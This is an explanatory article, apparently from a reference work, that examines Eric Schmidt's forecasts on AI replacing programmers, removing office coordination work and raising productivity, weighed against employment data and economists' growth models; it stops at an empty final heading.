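# Eric Schmidt on AI's effects on jobs, programming and productivity

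## Who Eric Schmidt is and how to read his forecasts

Eric Schmidt (born 1955) is an American computer scientist, executive and investor who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. He is now one of the most quoted forecasters of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work. He has said that AI would replace most programmers within a year, that productivity could grow by 30 percent a year, and that the economy will still create more jobs than it loses. Schmidt moves, sometimes within one answer, between what he expects and what he says AI builders in San Francisco expect, and his own dates are usually later than theirs. Journalists tend to report these claims one at a time and as his own predictions, which is often a mistake.

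Schmidt was a programmer before he was a manager. He said in a March 2026 conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that he wrote code in high school, moved to the Bay Area at 21 and worked on the Unix operating system at Berkeley and Bell Labs. After his decade as Google's chief executive, he stayed on as executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, until the start of 2018.

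Much of his later work concerns government. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created. He also co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes the think tank's 2025 exhibition for defence officials and technology firms. He co-founded Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, and in 2025 he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket manufacturer. The rocket business has given him a first-hand example of work that machines cannot yet do. In March 2026 he said that current robots could not fit a rocket's tubes together to precise tolerances.

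Schmidt wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. They wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher and *Genesis* (2024) with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft.

### His financial interests

Schmidt owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 20 October. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and it is unclear whether he has sold any shares. He invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021 in the company's Series A, an early funding round that valued it at $461 million. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a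 $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). At that price, 1 percent is worth about $15 billion. Bloomberg put the rest of his fortune at $57.5 billion.

His other AI investments include Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. He told the March 2026 audience that he had started a data centre company with friends after testifying to Congress that the United States would be 92 gigawatts short of power by 2030.

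Interests on this scale are a good reason to check his forecasts against outside evidence, but they don't show whether a forecast is true, and they don't explain everything he says. His optimism about jobs goes back at least to 2014, seven years before he bought into Anthropic, though he was then chairman of Google, which had its own reasons to reassure people about automation. He also speaks against his interest on one point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems with little or no human direction. An Anthropic shareholder gains if investors think this is close, but Schmidt has repeatedly told audiences that it is further off than the people building it believe.

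Schmidt's word alone should count for less when he reassures people about employment, because that message serves his financial interest. Anthropic went public amid widespread anxiety that AI threatens livelihoods, and a shareholder has good reason to want that anxiety calmed.

Schmidt has backed some of the people whose beliefs he passes on, which gives him unusually good access to what they think but makes him a poor independent check on it. He knew Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before the company existed and visited him at home in 2018, according to *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

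### What he said about work before ChatGPT

Schmidt's early position changed little in eight years. In 2014 he told a Financial Times event in New York that fears of job losses from automation were normal but "to some degree misguided", Donnelly reports in *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns*. His example was the loom, which caused "absolute dislocation" but, he argued, left everyone better off.

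That is an argument about net job loss. Gross job loss counts the jobs that disappear, while net job loss subtracts the jobs created over the same period. If a town's mills dismiss 100 weavers and its new factories hire 120 machine operators, the gross loss is 100 jobs and the net result is a gain of 20. The dismissed weavers may not be among the 120 people hired. Schmidt added that wages rise when computers arrive, and that people who work with computers earn more than people who do not. That pay gap is weak evidence that computers raise wages, since employers tend to give computers to workers who already earn more.

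In March 2016 Schmidt was in Seoul to watch AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, play the Go champion Lee Sedol. He conceded there that people doing "routine, repetitive tasks will be at risk" (Meyer, 2016, *Google’s Schmidt Sees AI Evolution As ‘Natural’ Despite Job Displacement*). He accepted that machines would displace workers, by taking their jobs or removing the demand for their kind of work, but he still called AI a "natural next step" because, he said, it would make everybody smarter.

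Two weeks later, at Columbia University, he narrowed the range of jobs he considered at risk. He said only very low-skill, repetitive work would suffer, including some sports and company earnings reports in journalism, whereas creative and caring jobs were "robust against everything". Roberts (2016), in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, also quoted him as seeing no evidence that technology "creates a permanent underclass". Of all his early claims, the one about low-skill work is the most at odds with his later views. By April 2025 he expected programmers, who are neither low-skilled nor badly paid, to be affected first.

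According to Futurism's *Google Exec*, Schmidt told the Viva Technology conference in Paris in 2017 that computers would make people smarter, and said, "If you make people smarter, their wages go up, not down." He also predicted that the number of jobs would rise.

His best-known line from this period is "Automation is about tasks, not jobs", from a lecture in London. City AM's *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt*, which reported the line, is undated, but it mentions that he had left Alphabet's chair "earlier this year" and that third-quarter productivity figures had come out "this month", which points to November 2018. A task is one piece of work, such as writing a function, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. A programmer with a tool that writes functions still has to find out what the customer wants. People who repeat the line tend to leave out Schmidt's condition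 that it holds until "the robot shows up and can replace you and me", which he thought was a long way off.

The same lecture contains his case for wanting automation. Britain was ageing, a smaller share of its people would be working, and those people would have to produce more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a translator who goes from 2 pages an hour to 2.5 has become 25 percent more productive. What happens to her work then depends on demand, because

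hours of work = output ÷ output per hour.

Her hours fall by 20 percent if her clients want the same number of pages, and stay the same if they want 25 percent more. Schmidt's optimism is justified only if demand keeps up with productivity or the number of workers shrinks.

Schmidt told FOX Business, "I'm absolutely convinced that there's going to be a huge job shortage," and explained that he meant too few people to fill the open jobs. Anyone who saw only the headline, *Former Google CEO ‘absolutely convinced’ AI will create 'huge jobs shortage'*, could easily have thought he meant too few jobs. The interview is undated, but a reference to Elon Musk's remarks at the South by Southwest conference "last year" suggests 2019.

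He gave the fullest version in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, in the PBS interview *Eric Schmidt* (2022). He said economists agreed that for the next 30 years there would be too few people for the available jobs, mainly because birth rates in advanced countries had fallen and those countries would not admit enough immigrants. The interviewer, Margaret Hoover, objected that research from MIT, Oxford and McKinsey predicted considerable displacement within ten years. He answered that people would need retraining: "So the jobs will be there, but the right people won't be there." This is a significant concession, because a displaced worker who cannot retrain is out of work however many vacancies there are. *The Age of AI* had already urged societies to prepare other sources of income and fulfilment for the displaced.

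The argument from birth rates is about the supply of workers, so it fails if AI cuts the demand for them faster than ageing cuts the supply. Schmidt did not expect that in 2022, because he pictured AI as an assistant that would advise while the human flew the plane.

### The San Francisco Consensus

Since 2025, Schmidt has described a set of beliefs he calls the San Francisco Consensus because, he says, nearly everyone he knows there shares them. In this view, AI will become more than an assistant.

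In an interview recorded in June 2025 for the podcast Moonshots (2025), Schmidt gave two reasons why machines should take over programming and mathematics first. Both fields use a smaller vocabulary than human language, which makes them simpler to compute. They are also "scale-free", meaning that a system can practise on problems without sensors or data from the physical world, so the only limit is electricity. In March 2026 he added that the system needs an evaluation function, a test of whether its output is any good.

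AI agents then extend the progress to other work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools and checking its results. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* recounts a July 2025 talk in Paris in which Schmidt gave the example of building a house. One agent finds the land, another works out the rules, and others design the building and choose the contractor. He claimed that every business and government runs on workflows like this.

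The next step is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Schmidt means a system as capable as the best human in every intellectual field. The last step is recursive self-improvement. He asks listeners to imagine a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that switches on an AI research agent. The company can run as many copies of the agent as it has electricity for, perhaps a million. In this scenario, progress speeds up and leads to superintelligence, which exceeds what all humans together can do.

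The weak point in Schmidt's forecasts is the step from programming and mathematics to other jobs. Those two fields come first because a machine can easily check its answers, and in most jobs nobody can write a quick test for good work. Schmidt partly acknowledged this in March 2026, when he said that today's systems need a validation function because they lack common sense.

Schmidt described the idea in an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he summarized it in three premises: ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, superintelligence may be two to five years away, and the benefits will be unprecedented. He also expressed some reservations in *The San Francisco Consensus*, pointing out that a widely held belief is not necessarily true, that Silicon Valley had been far too optimistic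 about the internet in the 2000s, and that some leading researchers doubt that large language models will lead to AGI at all.

Schmidt's spoken forecasts don't always separate his own view from the industry's. He opened his April 2025 forecast about programmers with "We believe, as an industry", according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, and an unofficial transcript, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, has the same phrase. The "we" includes him without committing him to a figure of his own. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control* reported the AGI date from that talk simply as his prediction.

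On later occasions he separated the two. The records differ in quality. The Moonshots transcript is clearly machine-generated (it has "soants" for "savants"), but Fortune (2025) quoted a LinkedIn post in which Schmidt repeated its five-year forecast almost word for word. His personal estimate from the Paris talk comes from the organiser's summary, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*. The Sociable quoted him giving a four-year figure at Harvard in December 2025, and the student newspaper's report, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (Brown and Rudavsky, 2025), has the same figure.

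| Occasion | What he says the builders expect | What he expects himself | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Washington | As "we": AGI in 3 to 5 years, superintelligence within 6 | No separate date | Al-Sibai; Straight Arrow News |
| June 2025, podcast | An "intelligence explosion" in 2026–27 | 1.5 to 2 times as long; expert AI "savants" in every field within 5 years; superintelligence within 10 | Moonshots |
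| July 2025, Paris | The whole world changes in 2 to 6 years, 3 on average | About 6 years; superintelligence within 10 | Sadki; RAISE Summit |
| December 2025, Harvard | Recursive self-improvement in 2 years | 4 years | The Sociable |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence in 2 to 3 years | No date; self-improvement is "not happening yet" | The Singju Post |

In these rows, Schmidt fairly consistently doubles the timelines given by the people building AI, so three years becomes six and two becomes four. At Harvard he said, "I double that." The rows date different events, so they do not show a forecast drifting over time. He has not described any separate calculation behind the doubling, so if the builders are wrong by a factor of five, he is wrong too. He does not dispute the direction of their forecasts. In Paris he said it was "not necessarily true that the consensus is true",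 but in the podcast he called the arrival of savants "pretty much in the bag".

Schmidt uses the term "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, which explains most of the conflict between his statements about whether AI has achieved it. In April 2025 he said, "The computers are now doing self-improvement," according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. In June he said the line had "already" been crossed, but he meant that systems learn from their own output within limited functions, and he added that they could not yet set their own objectives. His later denials concern a stronger sense of the term. In December he said it was "not true today", and in March 2026, after a week spent reviewing research on the subject, he said that laboratory tests worked only in limited demonstrations. The real thing, he said, would be a system that could obey the instruction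 "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned."

He discounts the first step much less. In the June 2025 interview, he said it was likely "in my opinion" that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two years.

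## Will AI replace programmers?

Schmidt's most quoted forecast was that AI would replace most programmers by April 2026. By then AI was writing much of the code at some software companies, but the United States employed more software developers than ever. Young people looking for a first programming job have done much worse than older programmers, and nobody has yet established how much of that AI caused.

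### How the claim changed

His forecast in 2024 was much milder. In a talk at Stanford University, which was removed from YouTube at his request, he said of programmers that "their productivity will at least double", according to Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Impact of AI Advancements*. He added that three or four companies were working on this and that he had invested in all of them. He also asked the students to imagine that everyone on the planet had a personal programmer who was not arrogant, did as asked and cost almost nothing. He did not conclude that people might then no longer need to hire programmers. When a student asked whether it was still worth learning to code, he said yes, for the same reason that English speakers study English.

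On 10 April 2025, at a summit on AI and biotechnology in Washington, Schmidt said that within one year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI ..." He described this as the industry's belief, but the headline in Straight Arrow News presented it as his own prediction. According to *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, his evidence was claims from OpenAI and Anthropic that AI was generating 10 to 20 percent of the code in their research programmes. Even a much higher share would not have shown that programmers were about to lose their jobs, because writing code is only part of the job.

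Two months later he was more careful. "Programmers don't go away at the moment," he told Moonshots. He expected junior programmers to go first, because the systems could not yet write all the code and needed very senior engineers to watch them. He added that this need "will eventually go away". In the same interview he spoke of computers replacing "most programming tasks", which is a weaker claim than replacing most programmers. He still expected deep cuts in some places. He imagined a finance chief deciding to replace a team of a thousand engineers with 50 people working in a new way, though he said that large companies make such changes slowly.

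At Harvard in December 2025, he described watching an AI system write an entire program. "Holy crap. The end of me," he said, according to the news report *'The end of me'*, and added that he had been programming for 55 years. He repeated his April figure of 10 to 20 percent for the leading laboratories. Almost two-thirds of the year he had allowed for replacing most programmers had passed by then, so he was probably quoting an old figure.

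In March 2026, a month before the deadline, Schmidt told the Abundance Summit that there was "not a thing" he could do as a programmer that AI could not. He had been convinced by a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run, which AI had written in another language, Rust. Yet he expected the very best programmers to "become more valuable, not less valuable", according to The Singju Post. He had always thought them worth ten times as much as those just below them, and somebody had to control the new systems, at least "at the moment". He also expected a few very large companies and a great many very small ones, "because you don't need as many people". Together, these remarks imply that a small elite would benefit while most programmers would be worse off.

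He also changed his advice to students. In 2024 he told them to keep learning to code, but he later wanted universities to teach every first-year student how to write instructions for AI. In a video caption that May, his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), similarly described software engineering as now being about managing AI tools, and no longer about writing every line yourself.

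### Why he expects programming to go first

Some of Schmidt's reasons concern code itself. It has a small vocabulary, and AI needs only electricity to practice writing it. Sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, already hold a vast number of examples, and a computer can check the results.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that puts names in alphabetical order. A test can run the function on a thousand lists and check that every result is in order with no names missing. If the function fails, the AI system changes the code and tries again without supervision. But a test covers only what its author thought of. If none of the lists contained a name like Ångström, the function could pass and still put that name in the wrong place.

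Schmidt's other reason is that AI's builders are programmers, so they automated their own work first. Programmers "invent what they need", he said in March 2026, recalling that he and his colleagues at Berkeley had built early email and messaging systems because they wanted them. He thinks this also helps explain what the builders believe, because they are watching their own skill lose its value. It is also a reason for caution, since people who work where AI performs best may overestimate how soon it will do as well elsewhere.

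### A program written overnight

Schmidt's most detailed example comes from a start-up he is involved with. A young programmer there, who works on user interfaces, writes a specification describing what he wants and an evaluation function that tests whether a program does it. He starts the AI system at seven in the evening, has dinner and goes to bed. The system finishes at about four in the morning, and he looks at the result after breakfast. Schmidt said the same work would have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google.

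That is 60 months of human work against nine hours of computing, but the two figures cover different tasks. Six months at Google would presumably have included agreeing on what to build, checking it and preparing it for release. The nine hours cover only writing, running and rewriting code. The programmer still had to choose what to build, describe it precisely, decide what would count as success and judge the result. Schmidt did not say how long the specification and the test took to write, or how much of the overnight work the programmer kept.

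The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call this pattern a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has squeezed the middle layer, they argue, while people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code, depending on the study. Those figures put a limit on what faster coding can achieve. If AI wrote code instantly and everything else took as long as before, then

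output per developer = old output ÷ (1 − share of time spent writing code).

A developer who spent 61 percent of the time on code would produce about 2.6 times as much, while one who spent 9 percent would produce only 10 percent more. Output would double, as Schmidt describes, only if the developer used to spend at least half the time writing code or if AI also sped up the rest of the job.

The best evidence on this point is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which Narayanan and Kapoor summarise. AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold, but releases rose by only 30 percent. By the formula above, that is about the rise we would expect if writing code had filled 23 percent of the working week. The gap between the two numbers is too large to dismiss, although releases are a crude measure because one can contain far more than another.

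Someone has to deal with the extra code. Shah and Oram (2026) write in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* that open-source maintainers are complaining about the burden AI-assisted programming puts on them. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the developer Simon Willison as saying that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

### What "replaced" could mean

Whether Schmidt's forecast came true depends on what he meant by "replaced": that AI would write most of the code, that firms would need fewer programmers, or that the occupation would disappear.

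The year he gave ended on 10 April 2026. He has also said that AI advances will take one and a half to two times as long as the industry predicts, which would extend his own deadline to between October 2026 and April 2027. But he said this in answer to a question about superintelligence, so applying it to programmers is a generous reading.

#### AI writes most of the code

On this reading, the forecast was about right and on time, at least for people who had adopted AI agents. In April 2026 the chief executive of Snap, which makes Snapchat, said that AI generated 65 percent of the company's new code. The eightfold rise on GitHub implies that agents wrote about seven of every eight lines, unless developers were also writing more code themselves.

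Developers don't always use the code that AI agents generate. In SWE-chat, a collection of logs that open-source developers agreed to share of their work with agents, the developers kept only 44 percent of the agents' code in the versions they saved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these developers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

#### Firms need fewer programmers

AI had not replaced the vast majority of American software developers by February 2026. Their number reached a record 2.5 million that month, more than 400,000 above its level when ChatGPT appeared, according to the economist Bessen (2026) in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*.

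Bessen's explanation is that demand grew faster than productivity. He divided the inflation-adjusted value of American software by the number of developers and found that output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew by about 9.3 percent a year. Those rates imply that the number of developers would grow by roughly 3 percent a year, and it has grown somewhat faster. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive because they cover just three years. At 6 percent a year, the doubling Schmidt forecast in 2024 would take about 12 years.

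Even if the number of programmers is rising, it might have risen faster without AI. In a study reported by Narayanan and Kapoor, Federal Reserve economists found that employment of people with coding skills kept growing after ChatGPT, but they estimated that it grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9 percent fewer jobs than there would have been otherwise. The method cannot count the self-employed, so it misses any developers who left their employers to start businesses.

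Counts of developers also differ. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Bessen's account of decades of growth. The two sources cover different periods, and estimates depend on whether researchers classify people by job title, skill or industry. None of these counts suggests that most developers have lost their jobs.

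This reading still fails if the deadline is extended to October 2026. In late November, Lerner (2026) reported in *Do programmers have a future?* that companies were laying off software engineers and that teams were shrinking, but he still expected the world to need more programmers. He sells programming courses, so he has a financial interest in that outcome. For the forecast to come true by April 2027, the profession would have to lose most of its members in four months.

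### Why beginners are struggling

Schmidt's June 2025 claim that junior programmers would go first has held up better. The most detailed evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), an update of a study based on ADP's payroll records. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do, and compares employment in these groups by age.

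Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The change came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

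These figures cover every exposed occupation, including customer service. Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* reports that, in an earlier version of the study, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, so that number may have changed. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, the blogger Seldo (2026) similarly concluded from labour statistics that beginners' prospects had collapsed while demand for experienced programmers was still rising.

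Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn on the job. This would fit Schmidt's picture of senior engineers supervising machines that do the juniors' work. But a fall of a fifth is far short of junior programmers disappearing, and AI may not have caused all of it.

Interest rates are one rival explanation, since they rose sharply from 2022 and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the gap remained when the researchers accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry cannot explain the whole pattern.

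Another possibility is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. This clearly happened in some places. When Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, it credited AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. Over-hiring explains the payroll study less well, because exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022, and then fell below it.

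Other doubts are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a plain-language summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

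Forecasts like Schmidt's may have led some companies to cut jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had already put to use.

### Could the occupation disappear?

AI has not replaced programmers, and nothing suggests that it will by April 2027. American statisticians count "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's designs, separately from software developers, who also help decide what to build. Schmidt's word "programmers" fits the first group best. The number of computer programmers has been falling for decades, however, so AI can't have started the decline.

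Bessen says the number of developers' jobs could eventually stop growing and start to fall for either of two reasons. People might stop wanting more software, as happened with cloth. Falling cloth prices created jobs for over a century, until people had so much cloth that lower prices no longer increased sales much. Or AI might produce software without human labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the second is unlikely even if AI keeps improving. Once a machine can make a decision, they argue, every competitor can buy the same decision, so people move on to harder ones. Law and professional standards can also keep a person responsible for the result. Seldo, by contrast, expects agents to take over everything except working out what people want. He rates today's agents as mediocre at reviewing, testing and running software, but sees no structural reason why they should stay that way. He still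 thinks the profession has a future, because he assumes the world's need for software has no upper limit.

The disagreement is about whether companies will release important software that no person has checked. Schmidt said the need for senior engineers will "eventually go away", which puts him closer to Seldo, but he didn't say when.

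## Office work and the claim of 30 percent productivity growth a year

Schmidt expects AI to take over much of the planning, reporting and meetings that fill the day in large companies. This is plausible for some companies, although his main evidence is one friend's layoffs. In 2025 he also cited a study in which productivity grew by about 30 percent a year, which is about ten times as fast as in America's last productivity boom. Economists have built models that produce growth approaching that rate, but these models assume that machines learn to do all human work.

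### The coordination tax

At the TED conference in April 2025, Schmidt said AI would eventually lead to "the computers running all business processes", according to Coconote's transcript of the talk, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. As in his house-building example, a different agent would handle each step, and the agents would pass results to each other in ordinary English.

Suppose a customer asks for a discount. In a large company, the salesperson asks a manager, who asks the finance department whether the company would still make a profit, and the finance department asks a lawyer about the contract. The answer takes a week, though nobody spends more than half an hour on it. In Schmidt's version, agents would gather the figures and the contract terms within minutes, and one person would decide.

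Schmidt uses the term "coordination tax" for the time a company spends on meetings, planning and passing information between people. As Google's chief executive, he sat in meetings for 12 hours a day, five days a week, and also worked at weekends, according to Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*. In October 2026 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI platforms could eliminate "much of that coordination tax".

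He told Tangen that some executives already use AI assistants inside workplace chat programs such as Slack to monitor the business. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, describes a manager following what employees are doing in real time and stepping in quickly if, for example, someone tries to leak data to a competitor. His example was a version of Claude, in which he has a financial interest.

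Meetings help people coordinate by passing information around and by settling disputes, and passing information around is probably easier to automate. An agent can tell the head of sales why the head of finance objects to a discount, but somebody still has to decide which of them gives way.

Long chains of agents also accumulate mistakes. If each of ten agents gets its step right 95 percent of the time, and nothing catches the errors, the chain gets every step right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Companies can add checks, but if people do the checking, the companies lose some of the time saved on coordination.

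### One friend and a guess

Schmidt cited a friend who had recently laid off 20 percent of his workforce, including the "glue people" who planned, coordinated and moved information around. In a company of 10,000, Schmidt said, "my guess is you've got a couple of thousand people who you don't need."

The friend's story is a second-hand anecdote. Schmidt did not name him, so nobody can check what the dismissed employees did, whether AI took over their work, or whether the company later had to rehire. Friends who regretted cutting staff may also be less willing to talk about it. Schmidt called the second figure a guess, and it matches the proportion of staff the friend laid off, so he may have extrapolated it from that one case. The headline of *前谷歌CEO：AI将消除大量协调成本* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), described large companies as running as usual with 20 percent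 fewer jobs, without mentioning that this was a guess.

The same report noted that the friend sounds a lot like Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare. Schmidt has not confirmed this, but Cloudflare is still a useful case because its figures are public. It announced more than 1,100 job cuts in May 2026, about 20 percent of its staff, after a quarter of 34 percent revenue growth. Prince kept the engineers and salespeople. He wrote that most of those who left were "measurers", meaning middle managers and people in finance, legal work and auditing (Angelo, 2026, *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*).

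If Cloudflare's revenue kept growing by 34 percent with a fifth fewer employees, revenue per employee would rise by about 68 percent in a year (1.34 ÷ 0.80 = 1.675). So a single company can easily exceed 30 percent growth in a year. But some of a company's growth may come from customers who leave its rivals, and a whole economy cannot grow that way.

Prince gave one concrete example of what AI had changed. About 20 people used to spend two weeks preparing documents for investors before each earnings report, and with AI the process takes three minutes. The old process took 40 weeks of work per report, or 160 weeks a year if the company reports every quarter, which is roughly three full-time jobs. Cloudflare would need several hundred savings of that size to account for 1,100 people. American law also requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts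 personally, however quickly AI prepares them.

As with the layoffs at Block and Snap, AI may not be the whole reason. The investor Marc Andreessen said that every large company is overstaffed, many by 75 percent, and that they can now use AI as a "silver bullet excuse". If he is right, the couple of thousand unneeded people Schmidt describes may well exist, but many were unneeded before AI arrived. Cloudflare also had a record number of open positions when it made its cuts, so its workforce may end up shrinking by less than 20 percent.

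### Thirty percent a year

Schmidt made a much larger claim near the end of the TED talk, when the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, asked what people would do once AI performed most economically useful tasks. Schmidt repeated his argument about ageing populations and said AI would "radically increase" productivity. He then cited a study which found that, given agents, new discoveries and enough computing power, "you'll end up with something like 30-percent increase in productivity per year". He warned that this finding rested on "a lot of assumptions".

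Schmidt was citing someone else's figure, and he presented it as conditional. He did not name the study, and his description is too vague to identify it. One candidate is GATE, a model of AI and economic growth that the research group Epoch AI released the month before, but nothing he said points specifically to it. At least one outlet misreported the claim as "per day" instead of "per year".

Compounded at 30 percent a year, output per worker would double in about 2.6 years and grow almost 14-fold in ten. At 2 percent a year, doubling takes 35 years. A company could use the gain to make the same amount with fewer people or to make more with the same people. The table shows both extremes for a company that starts with 10,000 workers.

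| After | Staff needed for the same output, at 30% a year | Output with the same staff, at 30% a year | Staff needed for the same output, at 2% a year | Output with the same staff, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,692 | 1.3 times | 9,804 | 1.02 times |
| 3 years | 4,552 | 2.2 times | 9,423 | 1.06 times |
| 5 years | 2,693 | 3.7 times | 9,057 | 1.10 times |
| 10 years | 725 | 13.8 times | 8,203 | 1.22 times |

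Schmidt's claim about office staff implies far less growth than 30 percent a year. A company that cuts 20 percent of its staff and produces as much as before raises output per worker once, by 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25). To achieve 30 percent growth every year this way, it would have to keep cutting 23 percent of its remaining staff each year without losing output. Even if every large company had 2,000 unneeded people in each 10,000, removing them all would supply less than one year of the growth he described at TED.

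### The models that economists do have

Schmidt said the economists he had talked to "have no models" for such an increase, but the economists Korinek and Suh had published one 13 months earlier in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

They treat all human work as a collection of small tasks, which machines take over starting with those that need the least computing. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, some work is always left for people, and the economy grows by about 2 percent a year. In another scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth then settles at 18 percent a year.

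The 18 percent comes from a short formula. Once machines can do every task, the economy no longer has to wait for workers, and its growth depends only on how fast it can build more machines:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η.

Here A is what a unit of machinery produces in a year (0.5 units of output), ρ is people's impatience to consume (0.04), δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year (0.1), and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to saving for later (2). That gives (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.18, or 18 percent growth a year. To reach Schmidt's 30 percent with the other values unchanged, A would have to be 0.74, which means every $100 of machinery would have to produce $74 of goods a year instead of $50. The model allows this, though it is a big change.

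The result depends on what else the model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stalls. When they let machines automate research as well, growth can accelerate without limit.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models more of the process by which AI raises output. Investment in chips and research increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips. The model also includes constraints on growth, such as the cost of expanding chip production quickly. Users choose the inputs, so it has no single growth forecast. Some of its omissions would make growth too fast, such as the lack of any limit on training data. Others would make it too slow, such as leaving out any speedup from AI in research outside computing. But *GATE* assumes that AI can eventually do every task. Even in the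 version where investors can doubt this, full automation remains the true outcome.

This causes a problem for Schmidt, who predicted this growth and said in the same TED answer that lawyers and politicians would still have work. In Korinek and Suh's fast-growth scenarios, growth accelerates because people are no longer needed for any task, and wages have collapsed by then. They also consider a world in which society chooses to reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for humans. That might protect politicians' jobs, but it wouldn't help the average office worker much.

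Schmidt was closer to being right if he meant that nobody knows what such growth would be like. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Korinek, who helped organise it, said "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). He had built a model with 18 percent growth but evidently did not regard it as a forecast.

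### The case for small gains

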